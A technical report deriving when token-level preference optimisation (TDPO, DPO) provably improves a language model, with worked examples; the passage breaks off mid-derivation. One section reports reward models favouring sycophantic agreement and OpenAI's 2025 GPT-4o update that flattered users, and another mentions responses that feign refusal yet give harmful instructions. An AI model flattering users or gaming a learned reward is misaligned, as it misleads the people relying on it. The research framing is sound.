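# When Token-Level Preference Optimisation Provably Improves a Language Model

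## Text generation as a series of choices, and what counts as improvement

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to produce fluent text and follow simple instructions. Developers collect comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then adjust the model to produce more of what the judges preferred. Most methods score or compare whole responses. Token-level methods work on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Several of these methods come with a proof that a model that does well on the training objective is at least as good as the starting model.

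A proof of improvement is useful because training alone does not guarantee it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, knew this before their methods were applied to chatbots. Achiam (2016) noted in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* that with many algorithms used in practice, an update may fail to improve performance or may lower it. Researchers in the field addressed this by proving a lower bound on the improvement and then maximising that bound, since an update with a positive bound cannot lower performance. The token-level proofs build on this work. How much they guarantee depends on how "improvement" is defined, and the definitions are easier to distinguish with some notation.

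### Prefixes, tokens and a reward at the end

Given a prompt x, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until the software draws a special token that ends the response.

In the language of reinforcement learning this is a decision process. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token. The policy, written π, is the rule that gives each possible next token its probability, so the policy is simply the language model under another name. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, stress that the prefix and the chosen token together fix the next prefix. A robot that decides to step forward may slip, but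 a token, once drawn, is just there at the end of the text. All the chance in the process therefore comes from the policy, and the probability of a response y is a product of token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The reward r(x, y) is a single number for the complete response, with no separate scores for its parts. Zhong and colleagues describe how open-source versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this job) put the whole learned reward on the last token and give every earlier token a learned reward of zero. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) saw a contradiction in this practice, because developers learn the reward as if the response were one choice but then optimise it as a long series of choices.

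### Value and advantage on two tokens

When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, one can judge a single token by the reward expected from there on. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definitions. The value of a prefix is the expected total reward if a given policy completes the response from there. The action value of a token is the expected total reward if that token comes next and the policy then completes the response. The advantage is the action value minus the value, which measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point.

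In an invented example, every response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the reference model (the fixed model from which training starts) draws each with probability one half. The rewards are 4 for AC, 0 for AD, and 1 for both BC and BD. Under the reference model, the prefix ending in A has value 2, the prefix ending in B has value 1, and the prompt alone has value 1.5. At the prompt, A therefore has an advantage of +0.5 and B has an advantage of −0.5. After A, the advantages are +2 for C and −2 for D. After B, both advantages are zero because the second token does not change the reward.

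A token's advantage depends on the policy. Suppose another policy always follows A with D. Under that policy, A leads to a reward of 0 and the prompt has value 0.5, so the advantage of A is −0.5, even though the rewards themselves have not changed. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues name the policy in their improvement lemma. According to the lemma, expected reward does not fall if, at every prefix, the average advantage of the new policy's token choices under the old policy is not negative.

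### The penalised objective

Developers rarely maximise reward alone. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text on which its makers trained it, and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up with high scores and poor responses. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model. For one prompt it is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is the average under π of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its size. The coefficient β > 0 sets the price of moving away.

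This objective has an exact solution, here the sequence-level optimum:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It is the reference with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Z(x), the sum of all the reweighted probabilities, makes the total come to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short proof. Solve the formula for r, put the result into J, and the objective becomes

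J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, so J is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π_β. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as moving π towards π_β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference as a prior distribution, the reward as evidence, and training as an approximation of the posterior.

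A smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. In the two-token case, AC has a probability of 25% under the reference. Under the optimum, its probability is 32% at β = 10, 63% at β = 2, and 99.5% at β = 0.5.

### From comparisons to a loss

The reward has to come from the comparisons, and the customary bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

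P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by about 1.1 is three times as likely to be preferred as the other. Since only differences in reward matter, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preferences or the optimum.

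Rafailov and colleagues used this to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from the closed form above, solved for the reward: r = β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is hopeless to compute, as it runs over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a comparison and drops out of the difference. With the trained policy π in the place of π_β, the loss is

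L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and the average runs over the comparisons. A gradient step pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, hardest on the pairs that the current model ranks most wrongly.

Here β determines how far a given strength of preference should move the model. Suppose judges choose one response over another three times in four. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, minimising the loss exactly would multiply the reference model's odds of producing the preferred response rather than the other by 3^(1/β). That factor is 9 at β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, and 59,049 at their default of 0.1. Both factors are calculated here rather than taken from their paper, and they suggest that a β of 0.1 does little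 to restrain an ideal optimiser.

### Four things "improvement" can mean

A proof that a model has improved may refer to its expected reward, the penalised objective J, a risk-adjusted value, or how good people judge its responses to be. The table, calculated for this report using the two-token case, shows how three of these measures can conflict. Its last column gives the average reward over the worse half of outcomes.

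| Policy | Expected reward | Objective J at β = 2 | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| A first, then as the reference | 2.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Always AC | 4.00 | 1.23 | 4.00 |
| Sequence-level optimum | 2.81 | 2.14 | 1.62 |

The policy "always AC" earns the highest reward available and still scores below the reference on J, because it has moved so far. A higher reward, then, does not imply a higher objective. The converse does hold if training starts at the reference. The divergence of the reference from itself is zero, so J(π_ref) is just the reference's expected reward, and J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) rearranges to

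E_π[r] ≥ E_ref[r] + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward must rise by at least the penalty. From any other starting point, J can rise while the expected reward falls. For example, a model that moves from "always AC" to the optimum raises J from 1.23 to 2.14, but its expected reward drops from 4 to 2.81. The same can happen in a second round of training that keeps the original reference. When J is an average over many prompts, the inequality applies only to the average reward, so the reward may still fall on some prompts.

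Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* that an expectation ignores everything about the distribution of rewards except its mean. A risk measure such as conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, accounts for the bad tail. Their improvement lemma is about a value adjusted for risk in this way, with the measure applied again at every token. The table applies the measure only once, to the finished response, but still shows that expected reward and risk-adjusted value can conflict. Choosing A first raises the expected reward from 1.5 to 2 but lowers the average of the worst half from 0.5 to 0.

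People's judgement is usually measured as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's response beats a baseline response. Rafailov and colleagues used both reward and win rate in one paper. For film reviews, they treated a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure reward directly. Summaries and dialogue had no true reward, so they reported win rates with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge.

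A win rate ignores the size of each win, so it can fall while the expected reward rises, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one model's responses always have reward 0, and another's have reward 10 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise. The second model has the higher expected reward, 1.2, but wins only about 41% of comparisons. A response can also win a comparison and still be harmful. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, mention a response that opens with a perfunctory refusal and then gives the harmful instructions anyway. It may well beat a response that gives them immediately.

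### The exact gain at the optimum

For the sequence-level optimum the size of the reward gain is known exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Start from the closed form solved for the reward, r = β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and average both sides, once over the optimum's responses and once over the reference's:

E_β[r] = β KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + β log Z(x)

E_ref[r] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_β) + β log Z(x)

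Subtraction removes Z(x) and leaves

E_β[r] − E_ref[r] = β [ KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_β) ]

The gain in expected reward is β times the sum of the two divergences, one in each direction. This formula holds for each prompt separately and needs no assumption about how rewards are distributed, unlike an earlier upper bound that grew with the square root of the KL divergence. The gain is zero only if every response the reference can produce has the same reward. In the two-token case at β = 2, the divergences are 0.333 and 0.322, and twice their sum is 1.31, the difference between 2.81 and 1.50 in the table. Subtracting the penalty leaves a gain in J of 0.64, about half of the gain in reward.

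The gain falls as β grows, even though β multiplies both divergences, because each divergence shrinks by a larger factor than β increases. The gain is 2.48 at β = 0.5, 1.31 at β = 2, and 0.24 at β = 10.

The optimum also does well by the other standards, at least for a single prompt. Since exp(r/β) increases with the reward, the chance of exceeding any given reward is at least as high under the optimum as under the reference. The average reward of the worst half of responses is therefore no lower than under the reference, and the optimum wins at least half its comparisons with the reference if the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with this same reward. Both results are worked out here, and the one about risk covers only a measure applied once to the finished response. The disagreements in the table come from policies other than the optimum.

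Actual training produces such policies. Training need not reach π_β to be useful. By the formula for J, any policy with a smaller divergence KL(π ‖ π_β) than the reference has a higher objective, and so a higher expected reward. But the shortfall can be large. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each distance from the reference, for a one-billion-parameter model on summarisation and a seven-billion-parameter model on a safety task. They then trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several responses to a prompt against one another. Even the best runs from an extensive search over settings stayed well below the limit at every distance tested.

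### When the reward is not the judgement

All of this concerns the reward that stands in the formula. For any other property g of a response, such as its true quality or its tendency to flatter, the change at the optimum is

E_β[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

a covariance over the reference's own responses. If g is the reward itself, the covariance cannot be negative. If g is something else, it can have either sign.

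Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula to agreement with a user's false belief. Perfect optimisation makes a model more sycophantic whenever the average weight exp(r/β) is larger for responses that agree than for those that don't. To measure how often rewards favour agreement, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Because the responses were generated under instructions to agree or to correct, this figure describes how the reward models score responses more than how any deployed system behaves. However, when they drew several responses without those instructions and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose with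 the number of draws on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement and fell on the others.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the true reward lost by optimising a learned reward depends on exp(error/β). A small β therefore magnifies such errors the most, although it also offers the largest potential gain. The errors depend partly on coverage, the degree to which the training data contain the responses that the new policy may produce.

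OpenAI had a well-documented failure of this kind in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Only some expert testers found its behavior slightly off. An improvement theorem could have guaranteed that the combined reward did not fall during that training run, but it would not have addressed the choice of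 signals, where OpenAI located the fault.

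## The condition that guarantees improvement

To guarantee that the expected reward does not fall, we have to compare an old policy with a new one that generates different texts. In preference optimisation, the old policy is normally the reference. The comparison uses the performance difference lemma, an identity that expresses the gap in expected reward through the advantages of single tokens. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it for general decision processes in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The proof is shorter for text because the choice of tokens is the only source of randomness.

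### The performance difference lemma

Take any response y with tokens y₁ to y_T. Let s₁ be the prompt, s₂ the prompt plus y₁, and so on up to s_{T+1}, the prompt plus the finished response. V_old(s) is the value of the prefix s when the old policy completes the response, and the value of a finished response is just its reward. A prefix and a token together fix the next prefix, so the action value of y_t is the value of s_{t+1}. The advantage of the token is then the change in value that it brings about:

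A_old(s_t, y_t) = V_old(s_{t+1}) − V_old(s_t)

Now add up the advantages along the whole response. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses to its two ends:

A_old(s₁, y₁) + … + A_old(s_T, y_T) = r(x, y) − V_old(x)

This telescoping sum holds for every response, whichever policy produced it. Averaging both sides over responses from the new policy gives the lemma, since V_old(x) is the old policy's expected reward on the prompt:

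E_new[r(x, y)] − E_old[r(x, y)] = E_new[ Σ_t A_old(s_t, y_t) ]

The right-hand side averages the old policy's advantages over responses from the new policy, which causes most of the problems later on.

We can check this with the two-token case from the previous section, where the reference's average reward was 1.5, A had an advantage of +0.5 at the prompt, and C had an advantage of +2 after A. For a policy that always writes AC, the advantages add up to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is the difference between its reward of 4 and the reference's 1.5.

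*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves the identity by recursion, which shows why no correction terms appear. If the new policy chooses the first token and the old policy chooses the rest, the expected reward changes by the average advantage of that first token. If the new policy also chooses the second token, the expected reward changes again by the average advantage of the second token, at the prefixes that the new policy's first token leads to. After T such steps, the new policy chooses every token, and the changes add up to the full difference in expected reward.

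Kakade and Langford worked with processes that may run forever and in which rewards are discounted by γ at each step. Their version therefore has a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and averages over the states the new policy visits, giving more weight to those it visits sooner. Zeng and colleagues set γ to 1 for text, and the factor disappears. In a general process the next state is partly random, so the cancellation works only on average, but in text it works for each response.

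### A condition at every prefix

A response passes through any given prefix at most once. One can therefore sort the terms of the lemma by prefix:

E_new[r] − E_old[r] = Σ_s d_new(s) Ā(s), with Ā(s) = Σ_z π_new(z | s) A_old(s, z)

Here d_new(s) is the probability that a response from the new policy passes through the prefix s, and Ā(s) is the average advantage of the new policy's next token there. Probabilities are never negative, so if Ā(s) ≥ 0 at every prefix, every term is zero or positive, and so is the gain. This is Lemma 4.1 of Zeng and colleagues, which assumes the per-prefix condition. The gain is strictly positive if Ā(s) is also positive at one or more prefixes that the new policy sometimes reaches.

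The old policy meets the condition with equality, since its advantages average to zero at every prefix by definition. The condition therefore requires that, at each prefix, the new policy's next token be at least as good on average as the old policy's, assuming the old policy generates every token after that.

Zeng and colleagues state their conclusion for the average over prompts in the data, but their proof supports a stronger one. The telescoping argument works for each prompt separately and can start from any prefix, so if the condition holds everywhere, the new policy is at least as good as the old one on every prompt and from every partial response.

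The result is much older than language-model training. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derive the same condition for states and actions in general. They connect it to policy iteration, a classic algorithm that evaluates a policy and then switches to the best action in every state. Kakade and Langford had already observed that switching completely to a new policy is safe only if the new policy chooses better actions at every state. Zeng and colleagues' contribution was to apply the condition to prefixes and tokens.

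The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a loss at one prefix may be needed for a larger gain later. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the first token leads either to a left branch, where the reward is always 0.1, or to a right branch, where the reference gets a reward of 1 only 5% of the time and otherwise gets 0. If the reference picks each branch half the time, its expected reward is 0.075, and the right branch has an advantage of −0.025 because the reference usually gets 0 there. A policy that always goes right and then always gets the reward of 1 breaks the condition at the prompt. It still gains 0.925 over the reference, the sum of −0.025 at the prompt and +0.95 after it.

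The sequence-level optimum, the policy that DPO aims for, behaves this way, going right with a probability that approaches one as β shrinks. The best policy under the penalised objective can therefore fail the per-prefix condition, even though its expected reward is never below the reference's. Failing the condition means only that this proof does not apply to a policy, and is not evidence that the policy is worse.

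### The one-step policy

One policy that always satisfies the condition comes from solving a small problem at each prefix. Zeng and colleagues maximise the average advantage of the next token, measured under the reference, minus β times the KL divergence of the new next-token distribution from the reference's. The solution is

π₁(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) exp(Q_ref(s, z)/β) / Z(s)

where Q_ref(s, z) is the action value of token z under the reference, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the one-step policy. It has the same form as the sequence-level optimum, but it reweights single tokens by their action values, where the optimum reweights whole responses by their rewards.

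Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q_ref(s, z) = β log( π₁(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ) + β log Z(s)

Averaging this over next tokens from each policy in turn and subtracting removes Z(s), just as it did for the sequence-level optimum. The reference's average action value is simply the value of the prefix, so what remains on the left is the average advantage:

Ā(s) = β [ KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π₁) ] at the prefix s

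Neither divergence can be negative, so the one-step policy meets the condition at every prefix and for every β. By the lemma, its total gain is β times the sum of the two divergences, added up over the prefixes of a response and averaged over the one-step policy's responses. The exact gain of the sequence-level optimum has the same form, except that its divergences compare whole responses.

*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general formula. It also covers updates that include a bonus for keeping the policy random, and this bonus changes the weight of one of the two divergences. Without the bonus, the formula reduces to the one above, apart from discounting.

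A one-step policy π₁ built from exact values improves on the reference in the penalised objective J as well as in expected reward. Its divergence from the reference over a whole response equals the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over responses from π₁. Subtracting β KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) from the gain at each prefix leaves β KL(π_ref ‖ π₁), which is also never negative.

Such a policy does not require retraining the language model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) keeps the model frozen and reweights its next-token probabilities during generation, using a separate estimate of each prefix's value. Other methods use the same advantages in training. For instance, one variant in *TokenRatio* (2026) models preferences between tokens as a logistic function of the difference in their advantages under the reference.

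### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, each a or b, and the reference assigns a and b probability one half at each position. The rewards are 4 for aa, 0 for ab, and 2 for both ba and bb. Let β be 1.

Under the reference, the prefix ending in a has value 2, the average of 4 and 0. The prefix ending in b also has value 2. With equal action values at the prompt, the one-step policy keeps the first token at 50–50. After a, it weights the second tokens by e⁴ and e⁰, which raises the probability of another a from 50% to 98.2%. After b, both second tokens earn 2 and nothing changes. The expected reward is

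0.5 × (0.982 × 4) + 0.5 × 2 = 2.96

against 2 for the reference. The formula gives the same gain. After a, the two divergences are 0.603 and 1.325, which sum to 1.928. Half of the responses pass through that prefix, and the divergences at the other prefixes are zero, so the gain is 0.96.

| Policy at β = 1 | Starts with a | Follows a with a | Expected reward | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
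| One-step policy | 50% | 98.2% | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| Sequence-level optimum | 79.0% | 98.2% | 3.52 | 2.87 |

The last row of the table, calculated for this report along with the values of J, shows a limit of the one-step policy. Once the policy has learned to follow a with another a, starting with a gives an expected reward of 3.93, compared with 2 for starting with b. It still starts with each half the time, because the update calculated the value of the first token assuming that the reference would choose the second. A second update, using the one-step policy as the reference, would correct this by producing a policy that starts with a 87% of the time and has an expected reward of 3.74.

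In the tree from *Q♯*, the same limit leaves the one-step policy permanently far below the best reward. Under the reference policy, the left branch has value 0.1 and the right branch 0.05, so the one-step policy goes left more and more reliably as β falls. In the limit its value is 0.1, which improves on the reference's 0.075, as the lemma requires, but is far below the available 1.

How much this matters depends on how the reference continues after a good opening. Zhou and colleagues also tested a path-finding puzzle in which several paths lead away from a central point and only one reaches the goal. Ordinary pre-training produces a model that picks the first step at random and then follows the chosen path correctly. The right first step therefore has a high value under the reference, and looking one step ahead is enough to find it. Controlled decoding was close to perfectly accurate on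 this puzzle, about the same as Zhou and colleagues' own method, which aims for the sequence-level optimum.

### Imitating successful responses

Other updates besides the one-step policy also meet the condition. Developers often sample many responses from a model, keep the successful ones, such as those with the correct answer, and fine-tune the model on them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses the ideal version of this practice, in which the new policy exactly matches the next-token choices in the reference's successful responses.

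With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, V_ref(s) is the chance that the reference succeeds from the prefix s. By Bayes' rule, the new policy multiplies the reference's probability of each token z by Q_ref(s, z)/V_ref(s). The new policy's average advantage is then the variance of Q_ref over the reference's next tokens, divided by V_ref(s). A variance cannot be negative, so the condition holds at every prefix. Russo shows that dividing this average advantage by V_ref(s) gives the chi-squared divergence between the two next-token distributions, another measure of how far the policy has moved.

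His simplest example shows how small the guaranteed improvement may be. One action succeeds 49.5% of the time, another 50.5%, and the old policy picks each half the time. Imitating its successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, one hundredth of the gain from always picking the better action.

In that example, the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails by chance. Text often involves no such chance, since a given answer to a sum is either right or wrong. In that case, the product of the factors Q_ref/V_ref along a response telescopes to r(x, y)/V_ref(x), like the sum in the lemma, so failed responses get a probability of zero. Exact imitation would therefore succeed every time on any prompt where the reference ever succeeds. This consequence, derived in this report, shows how far the ideal version is from ordinary fine-tuning, which learns from a finite sample of successes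 and does not reach 100%.

### Why one bad prefix can undo the gain

To use the lemma directly, a developer would need to know which prefixes the new policy will produce, and those change with every adjustment to the policy. Schulman and colleagues therefore replace d_new with d_old, the probabilities under the old policy. The result is the surrogate objective, an estimate of the improvement from prefixes that the developer already has:

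L = Σ_s d_old(s) Ā(s)

The surrogate can be positive when the true change is negative. Suppose the reference policy starts with token *a* 90% of the time and token *b* otherwise. After either token, it is equally likely to pick a token that earns +1 or one that earns −1. The new policy starts with *b* 90% of the time and with *a* otherwise. It always picks the +1 token after *a* and the −1 token after *b*.

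| Prefix | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | Average advantage of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Prompt + a | 90% | 10% | +1 |
| Prompt + b | 10% | 90% | −1 |

Both first tokens have value 0 under the reference, so the change at the prompt does not by itself change the expected value. The surrogate, computed on the reference's prefixes, is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8, but the true change, computed on the new policy's prefixes, is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. The new policy does better after the first token that the reference usually picks, but it picks that token only 10% of the time.

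Russo writes the true change as the surrogate plus a remainder, the sum over prefixes of (d_new(s) − d_old(s)) Ā(s). In this example the remainder is −1.6. Under the per-prefix condition the remainder may still be negative, but it can never outweigh the surrogate, because the two add up to a sum of nonnegative terms. The condition must hold at every prefix because a negative average advantage does little harm only while the prefix is rare, and the surrogate does not prevent the new policy from making that prefix common.

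Kakade and Langford describe a related "measure mismatch", in which states that the current policy rarely visits may matter a great deal to a better one. They address it by starting training from a more uniform spread of states. To guard against the losses that a complete switch can cause, they separately propose a smaller step that mixes the new policy with the old. In the example, if the policy follows the new rule with probability α at each token and the reference otherwise, the true change is 0.8α − 1.6α². The surrogate, 0.8α, is accurate for very small α. The true gain peaks at 0.1 when α is 0.25 and becomes a loss when α exceeds 0.5. Trust-region bounds make the idea of taking small steps precise for other kinds of updates.

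Reweighting the data does not remove the problem if it corrects only the next token. A common technique multiplies each sampled token's advantage by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at a fixed prefix this ratio changes only the distribution of the next token. The prefixes still come from the old policy.

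### Prefixes in a dataset

The objective that Zeng and colleagues publish averages over neither the new policy's prefixes nor, strictly speaking, the reference's. It averages over prefixes in a dataset of human preferences:

maximise E_{s from the data} [ Ā(s) − β KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s)) ]

In the paper's appendix, the proof of Lemma 4.1 averages over responses from the new policy. The next step replaces these with prefixes from the dataset without justifying the change, and the two averages can differ a great deal. The paper then adds the KL penalty to keep the model from degrading. For the dialogue experiment, it first fine-tunes the reference model on the preferred responses so that the data will lie within the model's distribution. This brings the reference closer to the dataset, but it does not ensure that the trained policy will stay close to the dataset.

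The exchange does no harm if every prefix occurs in the data and the policy can take any form. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each prefix, so how often a prefix occurs does not affect the solution, which is the one-step policy at every prefix. Zeng and colleagues say that maximising their objective leads to improvement, and they are right for this exact maximiser.

A policy that merely scores better than the reference on the penalised objective has no such guarantee. If the data consist of the reference's own responses and β is 0.1, the policy that lost 0.8 in the last example has a KL penalty of 0.1 × 2.45, summed over the two tokens, and a penalised objective of about 0.56. The reference scores 0 and the one-step policy, which is the best possible, scores about 0.93, so the policy that lost reward has still covered more than half the distance to the optimum. A developer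 who saw the objective rise from 0 to 0.56 could not tell whether the expected reward had risen or fallen.

Separately, even a policy that exactly maximises the objective can do worse than the reference if prefixes are missing from the data. In another example worked out for this report, the reference starts with `a` 90% of the time and then always gets a reward of 0. Otherwise it starts with `b` and gets 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.1. Starting with `b` has an action value of 1, so at β = 0.1 the best choice at the prompt is to start with `b` almost always. If no response in the data starts with `b`, the objective doesn't depend on what the policy does after `b`. A policy that always continues from `b` to the reward of 0 is then one of the maximisers, and its expected reward is 0, down from the reference's 0.1.

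Real datasets leave out nearly all possible prefixes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token openings for a single prompt. Language models usually give every token nonzero probability, so in principle the new policy can reach any of these openings. Its behaviour at a prefix outside the data depends on how the network generalises from the prefixes in the data.

The condition is also hard to satisfy where data do exist. Schulman and colleagues say that some states with a negative average advantage are typically unavoidable when advantages have to be estimated and policies approximated. The lemma implies that if the average advantage is never below −ε, the expected reward can fall by at most ε times the average length of the new policy's responses. But over a response of 500 tokens, a shortfall of only 0.001 per token could add up to 0.5, which is half the range of a reward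 between 0 and 1. Kakade and Langford quote a similar limit for policies that act greedily on approximate values, which also grows with the length of the process.

Zhou and colleagues tested a one-step policy using estimated values. They steered eight-billion-parameter Llama models on grade-school and competition mathematics problems, with a one-billion-parameter model estimating the values. If the values were exact, the policy could not do worse than the unsteered model at any β, at least when sampling directly from its probabilities. With estimates, it did better in three of the four main comparisons, in one case raising accuracy from 69.1% to 77.8%. In the fourth, accuracy fell from 25.4% to 24.9% on 500 problems, too small a difference to mean much. The failure was clearer when they lowered β on the grade-school problems, as the steered model moved far from the original and eventually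 became less accurate than it.

Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier methods learn their values only from text that the reference produced. These estimates may be accurate on that text but wrong on text that the steered model writes. In their method, therefore, the steered model begins a response, the reference continues it from a random point, and the values are learned from the reward at the end. A second round of this training raised accuracy on held-out problems by about one percentage point on both sets, though some of that gain may come from having more data.

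## From the token-level objective to a preference loss

A preference dataset records which of two responses a judge chose, but not the action values from which the one-step policy is built. Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO), which Zeng and colleagues developed around their improvement lemma, therefore expresses the judges' choices in terms of advantages, expresses the advantages in terms of the one-step policy, and then replaces the one-step policy with the policy being trained. This derivation gives the loss TDPO1. Zeng and colleagues prefer a modified version, TDPO2, which leads to a different policy.

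### Preferences as sums of advantages

By the telescoping sum behind the performance difference lemma, the reward of a response is the value of its prompt plus the advantages of its tokens:

r(x, y) = V_ref(x) + Σ_t A_ref(s_t, y_t)

Two responses to the same prompt share V_ref(x), so it drops out of their reward difference. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( Σ_t A_ref(s_t, y_t) − Σ_t A_ref(s′_t, y′_t) )

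where s′_t are the prefixes of y′. To prove this, Zeng and colleagues assume that the reward of a response is a sum of token rewards. *TIS-DPO* (2024), a later method that gives tokens different weights, repeats the derivation with the same assumption.

The assumption allows for judges who care about a response as a whole, because a token's reward may depend on everything before it. The entire reward can arrive with the last token, with zeros elsewhere. Rewards collected before a prefix s count in neither the value of s nor the action values there, so the advantage of a token z is the same however the reward is divided among the tokens. It is the average reward of the reference's completions from s plus z, minus the average from s alone. The assumption therefore loses no generality when future rewards are not discounted, as here. The data still contain no more information about individual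 tokens than they do for DPO.

The Bradley–Terry model itself is more restrictive. If judges prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, no reward function can reproduce their choices, whether it scores individual tokens or whole responses.

### The regret preference model

Zeng and colleagues describe their formula as an equivalence between the Bradley–Terry model and the regret preference model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed the regret preference model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where they questioned the usual assumption that people compare pieces of behaviour by the rewards collected in them. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet crashed, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher reward so far, but most people would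 probably prefer the second.

Their alternative compares regret, which is the negative of the sum of the advantages under an optimal policy. Regret reflects the imminent crash because the first car's final state has a low value. Knox and colleagues also show that the two models coincide when transitions are deterministic and both pieces of behaviour start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Complete responses to the same prompt meet all of these conditions.

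The equivalence is therefore a property of the comparisons, not a finding about how people judge text. It also explains why Zeng and colleagues can use the reference policy's advantages where Knox and colleagues use an optimal policy's. Over a complete response, any policy's advantages add up to the reward minus a constant.

The choice of policy would matter for unfinished responses. In the two-token example from the previous section, aa earns 4, ab earns 0, and both ba and bb earn 2. The reference policy picks every token with probability one half, so the unfinished responses a and b both have value 2 under it, and the formula predicts that judges split evenly between them. An optimal policy would earn 4 after a and 2 after b. With that policy's advantages, the formula predicts that 88% of judges prefer a.

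### How the normalising term cancels

The one-step policy π₁ gives the action values in terms of probabilities:

Q_ref(s, z) = β log( π₁(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ) + β log Z(s)

DPO has one normalising term per prompt, which both responses share, whereas the token-level objective has a term Z(s) for every prefix s. Once two responses differ in a token, their subsequent prefixes also differ, so their Z(s) terms no longer match.

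They cancel within each prefix instead, because an advantage subtracts the reference's average action value, which contains the same β log Z(s). What remains is

A_ref(s, z) = β log( π₁(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ) + β KL( π_ref(· | s) ‖ π₁(· | s) )

The KL term is the negative of the average log-ratio under the reference. It is a forward divergence, with the reference as its first argument, whereas the penalty in the objective has the new policy first.

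Adding up the tokens of a response turns the log-ratios into a log-ratio for the whole response and leaves a sum of divergences. Zeng and colleagues call this sum the sequential KL divergence. For a policy π it is

D_π(y) = Σ_t KL( π_ref(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t) )

with the sum running over the prefixes that y passes through. The last move is to replace π₁ with the policy in training, which gives each response the score

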